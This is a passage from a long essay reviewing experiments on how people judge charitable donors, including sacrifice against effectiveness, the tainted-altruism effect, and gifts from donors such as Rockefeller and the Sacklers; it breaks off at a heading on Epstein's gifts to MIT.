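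Their results may also understate the importance of sacrifice. Participants rated the useful help 3.6 points more beneficial than the useless help, but rated the costly help only 0.75 points costlier than the low-cost help. Dividing the gains in warmth by these differences gives about 0.13 points of warmth for each point of benefit and 0.52 for each point of cost. This rough calculation suggests that Japanese observers, too, may treat sacrifice as better evidence of kindness than benefit.

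Observers don't always reward greater sacrifice, however. Klein, Grossmann and colleagues (2015), in *It pays to be nice, but not really nice*, asked 1,240 people in seven countries to judge a man who received the equivalent of about $6 and could share it with a stranger. Among Americans, ratings of his warmth rose from 2.97 if he gave nothing to 6.08 if he gave half, but only to 6.43 if he gave it all. British ratings hardly changed between half and all, and Turkish participants rated him less warm if he gave everything than if he gave half.

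Evolutionary game theorists reported a similar result in 2020, from five experiments on why people give ineffectively. People who could reward a donor ignored both the effectiveness of the gift and the amount. That conflicts with Johnson's finding about gift size, unless only very large differences, such as $20 against $2,000, affect praise. The same researchers found that people pay more attention to effectiveness when helping themselves or their families than when helping strangers. They argue that social rewards (praise, trust and status) depend on behaviour that is clearly defined and easy to see, and that observers can't easily see how well a gift worked. In their account, donors therefore come, through evolution or learning, to care more about giving than about what the gift achieves.

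This explanation has an advantage over the idea that people can't handle the numbers, because people who handle such numbers for their own families should be able to handle them for strangers. But they may also put more effort into the numbers for their families because they care more about them.

### Two donors side by side

Most of these participants judged a donor alone, which psychologists call separate evaluation. People give results much more weight in joint evaluation, where they see two or more options side by side. In the last of five studies in *Dimensions of Altruism* (Johnson, 2018), participants saw a large donation to a less effective charity alongside a small donation to a more effective one, and they praised the small donation more.

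In eleven studies for the doctoral dissertation *The Sacrifice Halo*, Nemirow (2022) tested more fully whether praise follows sacrifice or results. Participants rated candidates for a moral prize, including an effective donor, an ineffective donor and someone who had given nothing. When participants saw a candidate alone, they praised giving and giving generously, but gave no extra praise for giving effectively. When they saw candidates side by side, they rated the effective donor above the ineffective one, though the difference was small compared with the credit for giving at all.

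This may be partly because observers rarely think about what else a donor could have done. When Nemirow asked participants which alternatives a donor had considered, only about a quarter mentioned any. Three times as many mentioned spending the money on oneself as giving it to another charity. So most people who thought of an alternative were comparing the donor with someone who spent the money on themselves, and even an inefficient donor looks good in that comparison.

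It is also hard to tell whether $200 is a good price for curing one child's blindness without knowing what other charities' work costs. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* reports that donors have the same difficulty. People who saw one charity at a time gave more to charities with a lower overhead ratio, the share of the budget spent on administration. People who saw two charities together gave more to the one that saved more lives for the money, even when its overheads were high.

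These reversals help separate two of the possible reasons for discounting lives. If observers excluded the number of lives saved on principle, they should also exclude it when they see two donors side by side, but many of them don't. Some had probably overlooked the number or hadn't known what to make of it. Others may have switched from judging the donor's character to judging which gift was better once they had two to compare.

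*Impediments to Effective Altruism* found that information about effectiveness had only a limited influence on which charity people chose, even when they could easily compare it. One likely reason is that people often see the choice of a cause as a matter of taste.

### Giving time and showing feeling

When people compare two donors directly, they can give more praise to the less useful one if she seems to care more. In *Moral signaling through donations of money and time*, Johnson and Park (2021) asked participants to compare two women who each earn about $70,000 a year. Megan spends a week in Nepal building houses, and Kate gives a week's salary, $1,350, to a charity that hires local carpenters to build them. Asked whose action was more praiseworthy, participants favoured Megan by 0.84 points on a scale from −5 to 5. They thought Kate had probably done slightly more good (a difference of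 0.30 points, p = .051). They also thought Megan cared more about the people she was helping, and this mattered more to their praise than the benefits did.

Johnson and Park then made the two gifts as equal as they could. Both women worked in veterinary medicine, both gave the equivalent of 40 hours' work, and each gift saved ten animals. The volunteer's lead grew to 1.42 points. Participants now also believed that she had done more good, although the descriptions said that each gift saved the same number of animals, so admiration for her seems to have raised their estimate of what her gift achieved. It made no difference whether the animals were parrots and dolphins or rats and pigeons. Participants with more utilitarian views were no more likely to favour the woman who gave money.

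Calculation can also make a donor look worse. *Does maximizing good make people look bad?* (Montealegre, Bush and colleagues, 2025) describes seven studies comparing "deliberators", who think about how cost-effective a charity is, with "empathizers", who respond to the feelings of the people they help. Observers judged deliberators to be less moral and less desirable as social partners. Careful donors fared worse here than in Johnson's experiments, where the effective donor got little extra credit for her results.

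Erlandsson and colleagues found a similar pattern. A donor who was moved by the sight of need and gave $10 a month scored 3.22, while one who felt little but gave $50 scored 2.58. Feeling and calculation can go together, though observers who judge this way seem to assume that someone who calculates must feel less. Law (2026) studied effective altruists and other unusually altruistic people and found that empathy and reasoning together often predicted the greatest willingness to treat everyone's welfare equally and to do as much good as possible.

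### Donors who could have been replaced

The experiments so far varied how many people a donor helped, but not whether someone else would have helped them anyway. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) studied that question using an imaginary village where building a ship takes one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. For each builder, between zero and three other people in the same trade might have taken their place. Fifty participants rated how responsible each of the three builders was for the finished ship, from 0 to 100.

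Wu and Gerstenberg's model calculates the chance that somebody would have filled a missing builder's place:

replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

Here n is the number of possible replacements, and each p is the chance that a given replacement would have agreed to help. If there are three spare carpenters and each had a one-half chance of agreeing, replaceability is 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875. The village would have had a seven in eight chance of getting its ship without the carpenter who built it.

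Builders with more possible replacements got modestly lower ratings, and the first replacement made the most difference. On the line that best fits the answers, a builder nobody could have replaced gets about 88 points, and one whom somebody would certainly have replaced gets about 60. The carpenter in the example would get about 63, although by the counterfactual rule he deserves credit for only an eighth of a ship. Participants' ratings therefore fell between that rule and simply crediting everyone who did the work. For 18 of the 50 participants, a model that ignored replacements fitted the answers better.

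This seems a sensible compromise when two donors each pay for the whole of a life-saving project. Under the counterfactual rule, neither saved anybody, but ordinary observers would probably give both substantial credit. The evidence is indirect, because Wu and Gerstenberg asked about responsibility for a ship, not praise for a gift. Another fifty participants judged the gears of a machine in much the same way, although people don't praise gears. These judgments may therefore be mostly about causes, and praise for donors could follow a different pattern.

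### Invented donors and paid strangers

Participants who rated Julia from 0 to 10 had read only a few lines about a fictional person, and they lost nothing by rating her carelessly. They might react quite differently to a colleague, or to a billionaire they have disliked for years. None of these experiments included a gift of $1 million or a donor as famous as Gates. The largest number of lives saved was 140, in Erlandsson and colleagues' refugee example, so the results may not extend to gifts that save hundreds of thousands of lives.

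Johnson checked participants' attention by asking which kind of cause they had read about, not how many people the donation had helped. Someone who remembered that Julia's donation had cured blindness but forgot whether it had helped one child or ten would have stayed in the study, so it is hard to tell whether participants overlooked the number or deliberately ignored it.

Average ratings in his experiments were also high, between about 7 and 9 out of 10, which left little room to rate an outstanding donor higher. That is probably not the whole explanation, because Klein and colleagues say that people were also insensitive to extra generosity on measures with no upper limit, such as an estimate of how much a person gives to charity in a year.

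Many of the participants were Americans recruited online, who may be more used to psychology experiments than most people. The Swedish and Japanese studies, and the one in seven countries, make it less likely that the pattern is purely American, but many participants in those studies were students or members of online panels. The experiments also had conflicting results on whether larger gifts earn more praise. When people judge one monetary donor in isolation, they give little extra credit for helping more strangers. That finding is better supported than any ranking of sacrifice, feeling and results by their effect on praise.

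### What a costly gift reveals

Johnson explains his findings with the theory of costly signals, which are acts that reveal a trait because people without it would seldom make the sacrifice. *No good deed goes unpunished*, a review of research on the social drawbacks of helping, notes that a helpful act can reveal a person's character or intentions. Observers who want a trustworthy friend or business partner can therefore learn something useful from the act.

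Suppose an observer thinks Julia is equally likely to be generous or not. Suppose also that 60 per cent of generous people would give $2,000 in her position, but only 10 per cent of others would. Among 100 people of each type, 60 generous people and 10 others would give. Of these 70 givers, 60 are generous, so learning that Julia gave should raise the observer's estimate of the chance that she is generous from 50 to about 86 per cent.

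The observer then learns that Julia's money cured ten children instead of one. If both types of people know equally little about charities, the same share of each will happen to choose the better one. If that share is 20 per cent, 12 of the generous givers and 2 of the others cured ten children, so generous givers still make up 86 per cent of the group. The observer therefore learns nothing new about Julia from the nine extra cures, although they matter enormously to the children's families.

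The same calculation shows why one gift should matter less when the donor already has a good reputation. If the observer is 95 per cent sure that Rob is generous, the gift raises that confidence only to about 99 per cent, an increase of 4 percentage points compared with 36 for Julia. This fits the sharp fall in the effect of gift size on Johnson's character ratings.

The calculation changes if generous people take more care over where they give, because results then become evidence of character. Suppose half of them choose the better charity, which cures ten children, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Then 30 generous donors and 2 others choose it, so the chance that one of these donors is generous is about 94 per cent. For a donor to the worse charity, the chance is about 79 per cent.

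The size of a gift can also be a poor signal of generosity, because many rich people who aren't very generous might give $1 million, as the vain donor did. Perhaps 50 per cent of them would, compared with 60 per cent of generous rich people. In that case, if he was as likely as not to be generous before the gift, the gift raises the probability only to about 55 per cent, so observers who are unimpressed by his character are reading the evidence correctly.

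### Sound judgments of donors and bad incentives for gifts

The pattern is fairly easy to defend as a judgment of the donor. Johnson's participants were not told whether Julia had compared charities or knew how many children her money would cure, so giving her much more credit for curing ten children than for curing one would mostly have rewarded luck. Most of the ratings in these experiments also concerned the donor's character or how much praise she deserved, not the value of the results.

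Judgments of donors should depend on what the donors knew, and Nemirow found that they do. People thought less of a donor who had considered a more effective charity and rejected it. But people who knew about the better charity also thought somewhat less of a donor who had never heard of it. The costly-signal account doesn't justify this second judgment unless the donor should have looked harder.

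The mistrust of donors who calculate is harder to assess. It may be reasonable when choosing a friend, because someone who insists on the best use of every hour might decide not to help you move house, while someone who responds to whoever is in front of him probably would help. But most people who hear about a donor aren't choosing a friend. A child who needs malaria medicine benefits a good deal if the donor has checked that the medicine works, whether or not he would help a friend move.

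Ignoring the number helped would plainly be a mistake in judging an act, but these experiments don't show that people commonly make it. Johnson did not ask whether it was better for Julia's money to cure ten children than one, and nearly everyone would presumably have said yes. When Johnson and Park asked about benefits separately, participants leaned towards Kate's gift as the more useful but still praised Megan more. People go wrong when they conclude from a donor's ordinary character that her gift was ordinary too, or use their admiration for donors to decide where money should go. They do sometimes seem to make this kind of mistake, since participants credited one volunteer with saving more animals than the other when both had saved ten.

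Reasonable judgments of donors can also give donors the wrong incentives. By Johnson's estimates, a donor with $200 who wants praise would raise her rating by 0.16 points out of ten if she chose a charity that cures ten children instead of one, and by 0.40 if she gave another $1,800. Montealegre and colleagues found that people correctly expect deliberation to harm their reputation. Drawing participants' attention to reputation made them more likely to choose causes that aroused more empathy but were less cost-effective. By Sidgwick's test of what it is useful to praise, observers give too little praise for choosing cost-effective charities, which is what donors most need encouragement to do.

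Reputation is unlikely to be the only reason donors neglect effectiveness. In a 2026 meta-analysis, Hornsey, Spence and Chapman found a fairly strong correlation of 0.42 between charitable giving and effectiveness when researchers measured effectiveness, but a correlation of only 0.03 (interval −0.10 to 0.17) when they changed it experimentally. People may believe a charity is effective because they already like it, in which case better information alone would do little to change where they give.

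Still, the experiments suggest some easy ways to improve the incentives. Johnson proposes making both the size and the effectiveness of donations public, and side-by-side comparisons can help observers notice differences in effectiveness. Johnson and Park found that describing a gift of money as a period of work, such as a week's salary, reduced the volunteer's advantage and sometimes reversed it. A charity could therefore say that Kate gave a week's pay, that she compared several charities first, and that her gift cured ten children when the same money elsewhere would have cured one. If all of that is true, observers have good reason to think better of both Kate and her gift.

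## Experiments on donors who benefit from their own giving

Daniel Pallotta ran a for-profit company that raised more than $305 million in nine years for AIDS, breast cancer and other causes, and he earned nearly $400,000 a year from it. When this became public, people were outraged and the company soon collapsed. Newman and Cain (2014) write in *Tainted Altruism* that Pallotta reported that donations from one annual event fell from $71 million to $11 million.

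Even if Pallotta earned that salary in all nine years, his total pay was little more than 1 per cent of the money raised. The fall in that one event's takings was about 150 times his annual pay. His departure may not have caused the whole fall, but if it caused even a tenth, the charities lost far more in a year than he had earned.

Some of his critics may have objected only to the size of his share. Newman and Cain suspected that people object more generally to anyone profiting from charity, even when the profit takes nothing away from the people in need. The tainted-altruism effect got its name from their experiments.

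### Volunteering to impress someone

In the first experiment, 162 participants read about a man who volunteers for several hours a week at a woman's workplace, purely to win her affection, and does a good job. Some read that she worked at a homeless shelter, and others that she worked at a coffee shop. On a nine-point scale, participants rated him as less moral when he helped at the shelter (4.75) than at the coffee shop (5.62). They rated his work as slightly more beneficial at the shelter (6.33 against 5.83), but that difference could be due to chance.

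A third group, who read both versions, thought the shelter work much more beneficial (6.46 against 4.90) and rated the two men about equally moral (5.11 and 5.33). As in Nemirow's studies of candidates for a moral prize, people paid more attention to results when they had something to compare them with. The participants who read only about the shelter seem to have barely noticed the good he did there, rather than weighing it and deciding it was too small to make up for his motive.

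### A donation and an advertisement

Another of Newman and Cain's stories is closer to the case of the vain donor. Frank Mulberry owns a chain of department stores in the American Midwest. In one version he gives several million dollars to a children's hospital because the publicity will bring in customers, and in the other he spends the same amount on advertising to bring in customers. Of the 145 participants, those who read only this much rated the advertiser higher (6.34 against 5.70), but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .052).

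In *The tainted altruism effect*, Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with 501 Americans who roughly matched the population in age, sex and ethnicity. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any data. The gap was more than twice as large as before.

Both teams also told some participants what else Mulberry could have done. Those who read about the donation learned that he could have bought advertising instead, which would also have helped his company's reputation but given nothing to charity. Those who read about the advertising learned that he could have given the money to charity, which would also have helped the company. The table shows average ratings from the replication, on a scale from 1 to 9.

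| | Gave to the hospital | Bought advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Liking and approval, no reminder | 5.28 | 6.76 |
| Liking and approval, with reminder | 6.56 | 5.58 |
| "Acted as altruistically as he could have", no reminder | 3.98 | 4.96 |
| "Acted as altruistically as he could have", with reminder | 5.28 | 3.34 |

The third row shows the strangest result, which is absurd if taken literally. Participants thought that a man who spent millions on advertisements had come closer to being as altruistic as he could than a man who gave the same millions to sick children. Newman and Cain attribute this to the different comparisons the two groups had in mind. They argue that people who read about a donation made for publicity naturally imagine the same donation made out of kindness, which makes Mulberry look bad by comparison, while people who read about an advertising campaign don't think about charity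 at all.

Comparing Mulberry with a more generous version of himself is a sensible way to judge his character but the wrong way to judge the gift. A man who wanted publicity would presumably have bought it some other way if he hadn't donated, and the reminder draws participants' attention to that alternative. Asking whether the vain donor should have kept his money has much the same effect, and once participants had thought about that question, they preferred the man who gave.

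The reminder is somewhat leading, however. A participant who reads that "none of the money would have gone to charity" can probably guess which answer the researchers expect. The reminder also adds a new fact to the advertising story, that a donation would have served the company too, which makes the advertising look like a wasted opportunity. The experiment therefore shows that people readily give up their first judgment, but not that they would have reached the second one without the reminder.

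Newman and Cain also tested a real campaign, in which the clothing company Gap pledged in 2006 to give half its profits from certain products to fighting HIV/AIDS and malaria. People who read about the pledge rated Gap's morality at 7.12, compared with 5.86 among people who read only general information about the company. Adding a sentence about the half that Gap kept lowered the rating to 5.93, although the pledge already implied this. Also reminding people that Gap didn't have to donate anything raised it to 6.91. In this case, mentioning the profit cancelled the moral credit for the donation but didn't make Gap look worse than if it had given nothing.

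### Turning down money for a charity

A charity that turns away a good fundraiser has less money to spend, whereas a low rating on a questionnaire harms nobody. Newman and Cain asked 93 people to choose between two promoters for a large fundraising drive. "Daniel P.", whom they based on Pallotta, took a 5 per cent commission on what he raised, while his rival charged a flat $10,000. In one choice, Daniel would bring in $1.1 million and earn $55,000, while the rival would bring in $1 million. Half the participants imagined running a charity, and the rest imagined running a corporation that was raising money from investors.

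On average, people running the imaginary charity gave up $173,470 before they would hire Daniel, compared with $59,090 for people running the corporation. Both averages are imprecise, with standard errors of about $48,000 and $25,000. At $5,000 per life, a malaria charity could save about 35 people with $173,470. Participants running the corporation also avoided the more expensive promoter, so not all of that loss comes from a dislike of profiting from charity. People running the charity gave up about $114,000 more than those running the corporation, or 23 lives.

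The head of a real charity might have a good reason to make the same choice, since donors could find out about Daniel's commission and stop giving, as they may have done with Pallotta. But participants who ran the charity also rated Daniel himself as less moral (5.53 against 6.24), so they were probably not just thinking about how donors would react.

Alcala and colleagues gave this task to the same 501 people, who again gave up more money when they were running a charity and rated Daniel as less moral in that role (5.16 against 5.74). Following the original procedure, the researchers excluded 149 people, including 123 who had chosen Daniel in a test question where he charged more and raised less. Those 123 people were a quarter of the sample, which suggests that many people were not reading closely. Including everyone made little difference to the ratings.

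### Wanting a benefit and merely receiving one

Almost every donor gets something out of giving, if only a tax deduction or a warm feeling. In *Good deeds gone bad*, Carlson and Zaki (2018) tested whether observers object to the benefit itself or to giving in order to get it. In one story, Jane gives blood. Some participants read that she did it to get a gift card, to impress her friends, to feel good or to help someone in need. Others read that the same things happened as a result of her donation.

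In the second of two studies, 406 participants rated people like Jane from −5 (extremely selfish) to +5 (extremely altruistic).

| Benefit | She helped in order to get it | It happened as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Material, such as a gift card | −0.96 | 2.66 |
| Social, such as impressing friends | −0.48 | 2.65 |
| Emotional, such as feeling good | 2.89 | 3.22 |
| Helping someone in need | 3.80 | 3.25 |

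When participants had no information about motives or benefits, the average rating was 3.27. So participants assumed that people who help others mean well. A gift card that Jane hadn't sought lowered her rating by only about half a point. Her rating fell sharply only when she gave blood to get the gift card or her friends' admiration. Kant similarly denied moral worth to the shopkeeper who was honest for the sake of business, though he would have judged people who gave in order to feel good more harshly than the participants did.

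Another group rated people who did something neutral, such as seeing a film, at 0.32. This puts people who help for material or social gain below people who help nobody. Harrell and Traeger (2026) found the same in *Replication and extension of Carlson and Zaki (2018)*, and FORRT's *Good deeds gone bad*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists their replication as successful.

Carlson and Zaki's comparison is weaker evidence of a tainted-altruism effect than the Mulberry experiment. Mulberry has the same selfish motive whether he donates or advertises, so only the donation can explain the difference in how participants judged him. In Carlson and Zaki's comparison, participants knew that Jane wanted a gift card but knew nothing bad about the filmgoer. They also rated selfishness, and it isn't unreasonable to call someone who gives blood only for a gift card more selfish than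 a stranger on her way to the cinema. They might still have agreed that it was better to give the blood.

Donors can lose credit even when they gain neither money nor admiration. *Cheapened altruism* (Lin-Healy and Small, 2012) found in three studies that people give less credit to donors whom the cause has personally affected. Observers see a kind of emotional selfishness in them. A man who gives to cancer research after his wife dies of cancer would therefore look less charitable than an unaffected donor who made the same gift. *Relationship-Based Motives for Helping* (2025) reports four studies, with 1,882 participants, in which people judged helping for the sake of a relationship to be morally better than helping for reputation but worse than helping from virtue.

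This is partly reasonable. An observer can infer from the widower's gift that he cared about his wife, but not that he would help a child with malaria. Someone who wants to predict his other donations should give it less weight than a similar gift from a person with no connection to the disease. But this doesn't suggest that his money does less for cancer research.

### Claiming more credit than a donor deserves

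Giving a donor less credit is easier to explain than rating him below someone who did no good at all. Hafenbrädl (2026), in *Social Rewards Protection Theory*, proposes that people reserve praise, liking, trust and status for those who help at some cost to themselves. He combines the costly-signal account with research on hypocrisy, and describes the observer's judgment as having three steps:

1. The observer decides how much social reward the donor deserves, which depends on whether the good deed came from the donor's character or from a situation in which helping paid.
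2. The observer decides how much the donor is claiming. People usually assume that anyone who does good wants some credit for it, unless the donor indicates otherwise.
3. The observer compares the two. A donor who claims more than he deserves looks like a cheat.

On this theory, people penalize Mulberry when he donates, but not when he buys advertisements, because nobody expects admiration for advertising, while a donor in his position seems to be asking for admiration he hasn't earned. He should therefore be able to avoid the penalty by making clear that he isn't asking for any.

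Hafenbrädl tested this in six experiments with 4,732 participants in total. The first, with 798 Americans, reused the story of the volunteer (Andy) and the woman (Kim). In the original version, people again rated Andy's behaviour as less moral at the homeless shelter (4.63) than at the coffee shop (5.33). In a new version, Kim asks Andy at an interview why he wants to work there, and he admits he only wants to date her. The ratings were then almost identical (5.07 and 5.09).

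Andy's honesty closed the gap by raising his rating at the shelter by 0.44 points and lowering it at the coffee shop by 0.24, so about a third of the change came from people thinking less of him when he served coffee. When he was honest, he was rated no higher for handing out soup to homeless people than for handing out coffee to paying customers.

### Publicity and praise

A donor can also avoid claiming credit by keeping quiet. In Hafenbrädl's next story, Tom builds holiday resorts and cares only about making money. His company cleans up a polluted beach because tourists demand it, which also helps wildlife and local people. Participants rated Tom at 6.53 if the company advertised the clean-up, 6.98 if hardly anyone knew about it, and 7.15 if he renovated the resort's kitchen and pool instead. Keeping quiet therefore raised his rating to roughly the level he received when he did no clean-up.

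An earlier version of the experiment had a different result. In that version, Tom's company removed 30 tons of rubbish from beaches in the Maldives, instead of 1.5 tons from one in southern Europe, and the comparison was with building a private road to a resort in Alaska. Tom scored 6.68 even when he advertised the clean-up, compared with 6.09 for advertising the road. He scored lower than the road builder only after Hafenbrädl adjusted statistically for how much good participants thought each project did.

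That adjustment is reasonable for studying how publicity affects a reputation. But the unadjusted ratings, in which Tom scored higher, are a better test of whether people ignore results. A large enough benefit may outweigh the taint. The stories also differed in other ways, so the extra rubbish may not be why Tom scored higher, and Hafenbrädl has not tested the same deed at several sizes.

Judgments also depend on the kind of reward a person seeks. At a business school laboratory in Spain, 401 participants read about eight good deeds, each with a randomly assigned motive. One was a large donation to a charity that provides mosquito nets. Participants rated deeds done for praise, liking, trust or status an estimated 1.4 points lower on average than neutral acts such as buying two novels. They rated deeds done to feel good higher than the neutral acts, and deeds done to think of oneself as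 a highly moral person about the same.

So it matters whose admiration the donor wants. A man who gives nets in order to admire himself is not especially selfless, but he isn't asking anyone else for anything. About three-quarters of the participants gave the people who wanted social rewards a lower average rating than the neutral ones, so the result was not due to just a few harsh judges.

### A drug that saves thousands of lives

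Hafenbrädl's fourth experiment, with 1,195 participants, describes a donation that would save many more lives than those in most research on how people judge donors. Alex owns a small pharmaceutical company and expects to make $7 million from a new drug. She also plans to give the drug away in poor countries, where it will save at least a few thousand lives a year. She needs to borrow money, and she tells potential lenders about the free drugs but not about the profit. Participants rated the morality of her behaviour at 6.32. Another group read about an Alex who had no plan to give anything away and told the lenders about her profit, and they rated her behaviour at 7.45.

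Participants may have been judging how each woman spoke to the lenders rather than the value of what she did. As judgments of value, their ratings would be indefensible, because thousands of people a year would die under the second plan. Hafenbrädl tried to make the woman's silence about her profit harmless by stating that the loans were risk-free and paid fixed interest, so her profit did not affect the lenders' returns. But some lenders cared about the social effects of their money and might have wanted to know that she stood to gain $7 million.

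When Alex mentioned both the profit and the free drugs, her rating rose to 7.99, which put her above the woman who helped nobody, but only by about half a point. Reminding participants that Alex could have done business without giving away drugs raised the less open Alex's rating from 6.32 to 7.19. The open Alex gained only 0.22, which could be chance. Hafenbrädl takes this as evidence that observers already compare an open profit-seeker with an ordinary business and don't need the reminder. The open Alex was also closer to the top of the scale, so she had less room to improve.

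### Trust with real money

In the last experiment, 1,522 people each had 30 cents and could send some of it to a stranger. Hafenbrädl tripled whatever they sent, and the stranger decided how much to return. The strangers had earlier had a chance to donate a bonus to charity. Some refused at first but agreed when offered a larger bonus for donating.

Senders first decided how much to risk without knowing anything about the stranger, then decided again after learning what the stranger had done. On average, they cut the amount by 5.6 cents for paid donors who mentioned the donation but not the bonus, by 2.6 cents for those who disclosed the bonus, and by 4.6 cents for people who had kept their money and wished the sender a nice day. The difference between the 5.6-cent and 4.6-cent cuts was not statistically significant, so this experiment doesn't clearly show that doing some good is worse for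 a reputation than doing none.

The senders' caution was sensible. The paid donors had all refused to give without payment, so their donations were no reason to trust them more than other people who had refused. Those who admitted the bonus had chosen to be honest when they could have kept quiet, which gave senders some reason to trust them more. But honesty was not enough by itself, since people who admitted refusing to donate at all lost 6.8 cents.

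### Donors who announce good motives

Donors can lose approval by talking about their motives, even when those motives are good. Trenfield, Szanton and colleagues (2026), in *Charity or Solidarity?*, ran seven studies with 1,690 participants, who judged men giving $100 to a local organisation out of either generosity or justice. In the last study, some of the 393 participants read a description by the researchers, while others saw what looked like the donors' own messages on a charity's donor wall, with phrases such as "because of my commitment to generosity".

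When the researchers supplied the motive, donors moved by justice and donors moved by generosity both scored 4.1 out of 5 for moral approval. When the donors stated the motive themselves, the score fell to 3.8 for justice and 3.5 for generosity. Participants also thought that donors who wrote about their own generosity cared more about their reputations, and that rating rose from 2.6 to 3.2. This may be because donors who call themselves generous are praising themselves, while those who say they value justice are talking at least partly about the world.

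Trenfield and colleagues did not include a donor who announced his gift without explaining it, so their studies can't separate the penalty for mentioning the gift from the penalty for explaining it. Kraft-Todd, Kleiman-Weiner and Young, in *Virtue Discounting*, argue that doing good in public is itself one reason observers doubt a person's virtue. They call this a paradox, because people can demonstrate virtue and set an example only if somebody sees them.

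Staying silent about a gift also has a drawback if Singer is right that publicity leads other people to give. Trenfield and colleagues suggest that charities encourage donors to talk about justice instead of generosity. This is good advice for donors who care about justice, though it would presumably stop working if everyone learned to talk this way. A charity could also describe the gift on the donor's behalf, since participants were kinder to donors who hadn't spoken for themselves.

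### Wrong comparisons, false claims and bad character

These results have three main explanations, but none accounts for all of them. Observers may compare the donor with the wrong alternative, suspect him of deceiving people, or infer that he has a bad character.

The idea of a wrong comparison best explains why reminders reversed the ratings of Mulberry, and why the penalty disappeared when people read about the shelter and the coffee shop together. It doesn't explain why honesty helped Andy, since a volunteer with purer motives is just as easy to imagine after Andy has told Kim the truth. It also doesn't easily explain why many participants chose the fundraiser that left the charity with less. They didn't have to imagine an alternative, because they could see both promoters and exactly how much money each would bring in.

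Deception explains the experiments on honesty and publicity much better, and it can explain why donors lose approval by announcing their own good motives. Participants in the replication rated Mulberry as more deceptive when he gave to the hospital (5.06) than when he advertised (3.36). The reminder about advertising lowered his deceptiveness rating only to 4.34. Participants now liked him better, but he didn't seem more honest than the advertiser, so something other than suspected dishonesty must have affected how much they liked him. They may also have called him deceptive partly to express dislike, because nothing in the story shows that he misled anyone.

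An inference about character easily explains why observers care more about what a donor wanted than about what he happened to receive, and why they give less credit to people with a personal connection to the cause. It also accounts for the senders' distrust of paid donors. But it can't easily explain why Mulberry is judged more harshly for giving to a hospital, because he has the same motive in both stories. A brief reminder about advertising was enough to change people's minds, though it told them nothing new about his motive. That would be odd if they had judged him harshly because using sick children for publicity reveals a nastier character than using billboards.

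Hafenbrädl's theory combines the three explanations and accounts for more of the evidence than any one of them alone. Observers first judge the donor's character, then look for a false claim, and compare him with a sincere donor only if he seems to be claiming a sincere donor's reward. This explains why honesty and reminders can both help. The second step is the weak point, because it is often unclear what counts as a claim. Daniel P. was open about working for profit with the people deciding whether to hire him, yet they still gave up money to avoid him. Hafenbrädl could reply that anyone who works for a charity seems to be claiming some credit, but it is then hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

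A simpler cause of the hiring results may be that many people think charity and profit should not mix. Newman and Cain mention research on people's discomfort when money enters a relationship supposed to rest on concern for others, and Alcala and colleagues make a similar suggestion. Somebody with this view could object to Daniel's commission without thinking him dishonest or comparing him with a saint. The view is understandable, but it does serious harm if it means less help for the people the charity exists to serve.

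### Withholding praise and punishing donors

Hafenbrädl thinks it is useful to reserve social rewards for help that involves sacrifice, because the prospect of praise then encourages people to help when they have no other incentive. Sidgwick would probably have agreed. If people praised profitable good deeds as warmly as sacrifices, they would have less reason to make sacrifices. This is a good argument for praising Mulberry less than someone who gave up a holiday to help the hospital. It doesn't justify thinking worse of him than if he had bought advertising, because doing so gives people like him a reason to buy advertising instead.

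The vain donor with $1 million is in the same position. If he expects people to despise him for buying malaria medicine but shrug if he buys billboards, he may well choose the billboards, and about 200 people his gift would have saved will die. Observers can avoid this, without pretending to admire him, by treating him no worse for buying the medicine than they would for buying the billboards.

The donor can also improve how people judge him by being open about what he gains. A company might say, "This is good for our business, and it will probably prevent about 200 deaths." Judging by Andy and Alex, people would then rate the company at least as highly as one that had only advertised. Openness would help Pallotta less, because his critics objected to the profit itself. It also wouldn't be enough for a donor who had committed a serious crime, if the respect he gained from giving helped him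 commit another.

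## Cases of gifts from donors with bad records or associations

In 1905 the American Board of Commissioners for Foreign Missions, which sent Congregational missionaries abroad, accepted $100,000 from John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil. Many Americans believed he had built the company by crushing competitors, partly through secret discounts from the railways. Washington Gladden, an Ohio minister who held the highest office in the national Congregational council, called the gift tainted money and wanted the board to refuse it. It then came out that the board had asked Rockefeller for the money. The board kept it for its missions and never adopted Gladden's proposed rule against soliciting such donors.

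People who object to a gift like this can mean four quite different things:

- The money belongs to the people the donor wronged.
- The gift will buy the donor respect that he doesn't deserve and may misuse.
- Accepting the gift makes the recipient complicit, meaning a party to what the donor did.
- Contact with the donor contaminates, so decent people should take nothing he has touched.

The claim about respect is a prediction that evidence could show to be wrong. The claim about ownership concerns rights, because a thief's victim has a right to the money even if a charity would do more good with it. The claim about complicity is also a prediction if it means that the recipient will help the donor do more harm, but often it means only that nobody should profit from wrongdoing or seem to condone it. Contamination is closer to a feeling, and people seem to have it very young. *When tainted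 money should fund public goods* (Rahwan and Leuker, 2023) mentions research in which one-year-olds preferred one cookie from a good puppet to two from an evil one.

Gladden's complaint was mainly about complicity. He thought churches that depended on Rockefeller's money would find it hard to condemn how he had made it. That worry was reasonable, but if everyone had refused Rockefeller's money, medical research and campaigns against hookworm and yellow fever would have lost the funding his later gifts provided.

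### The Sackler name on museums

Members of the Sackler family owned Purdue Pharma, which began selling the opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1996. A Purdue company pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading people about the drug's risk of addiction, and Purdue itself pleaded guilty to further federal crimes in 2020. The family members involved deny wrongdoing.

In 2018 the photographer Nan Goldin, who had been addicted to OxyContin, began leading protests in museums that carried the Sackler family's name. The next year the National Portrait Gallery in London and a Sackler trust agreed not to go ahead with a £1 million gift. The Tate, the Guggenheim and the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York said they would take no more of the family's money. In 2021 the Metropolitan removed the name from seven exhibition spaces, but it did not return the family's earlier gifts.

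One of those spaces was the wing that holds an Egyptian temple, which opened in 1978, eighteen years before OxyContin went on sale. The drug's victims therefore had no claim on the money that built it, and the museum had not profited from their addiction. But the family was still gaining respect from having its name on the wing, which was a valid objection. Removing the name met that objection with almost no loss to visitors, whereas demolishing the wing or refunding the gift would have helped nobody who was addicted. By 2021 the family had little good reputation left to lose, so the decision probably mattered more as a sign of respect for the victims than for its effects.

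Courts should decide the claim about ownership, because victims can get compensation there. In November 2025 a bankruptcy judge approved a settlement that requires the Sacklers to contribute up to $7 billion over fifteen years.

### Epstein's gifts to MIT

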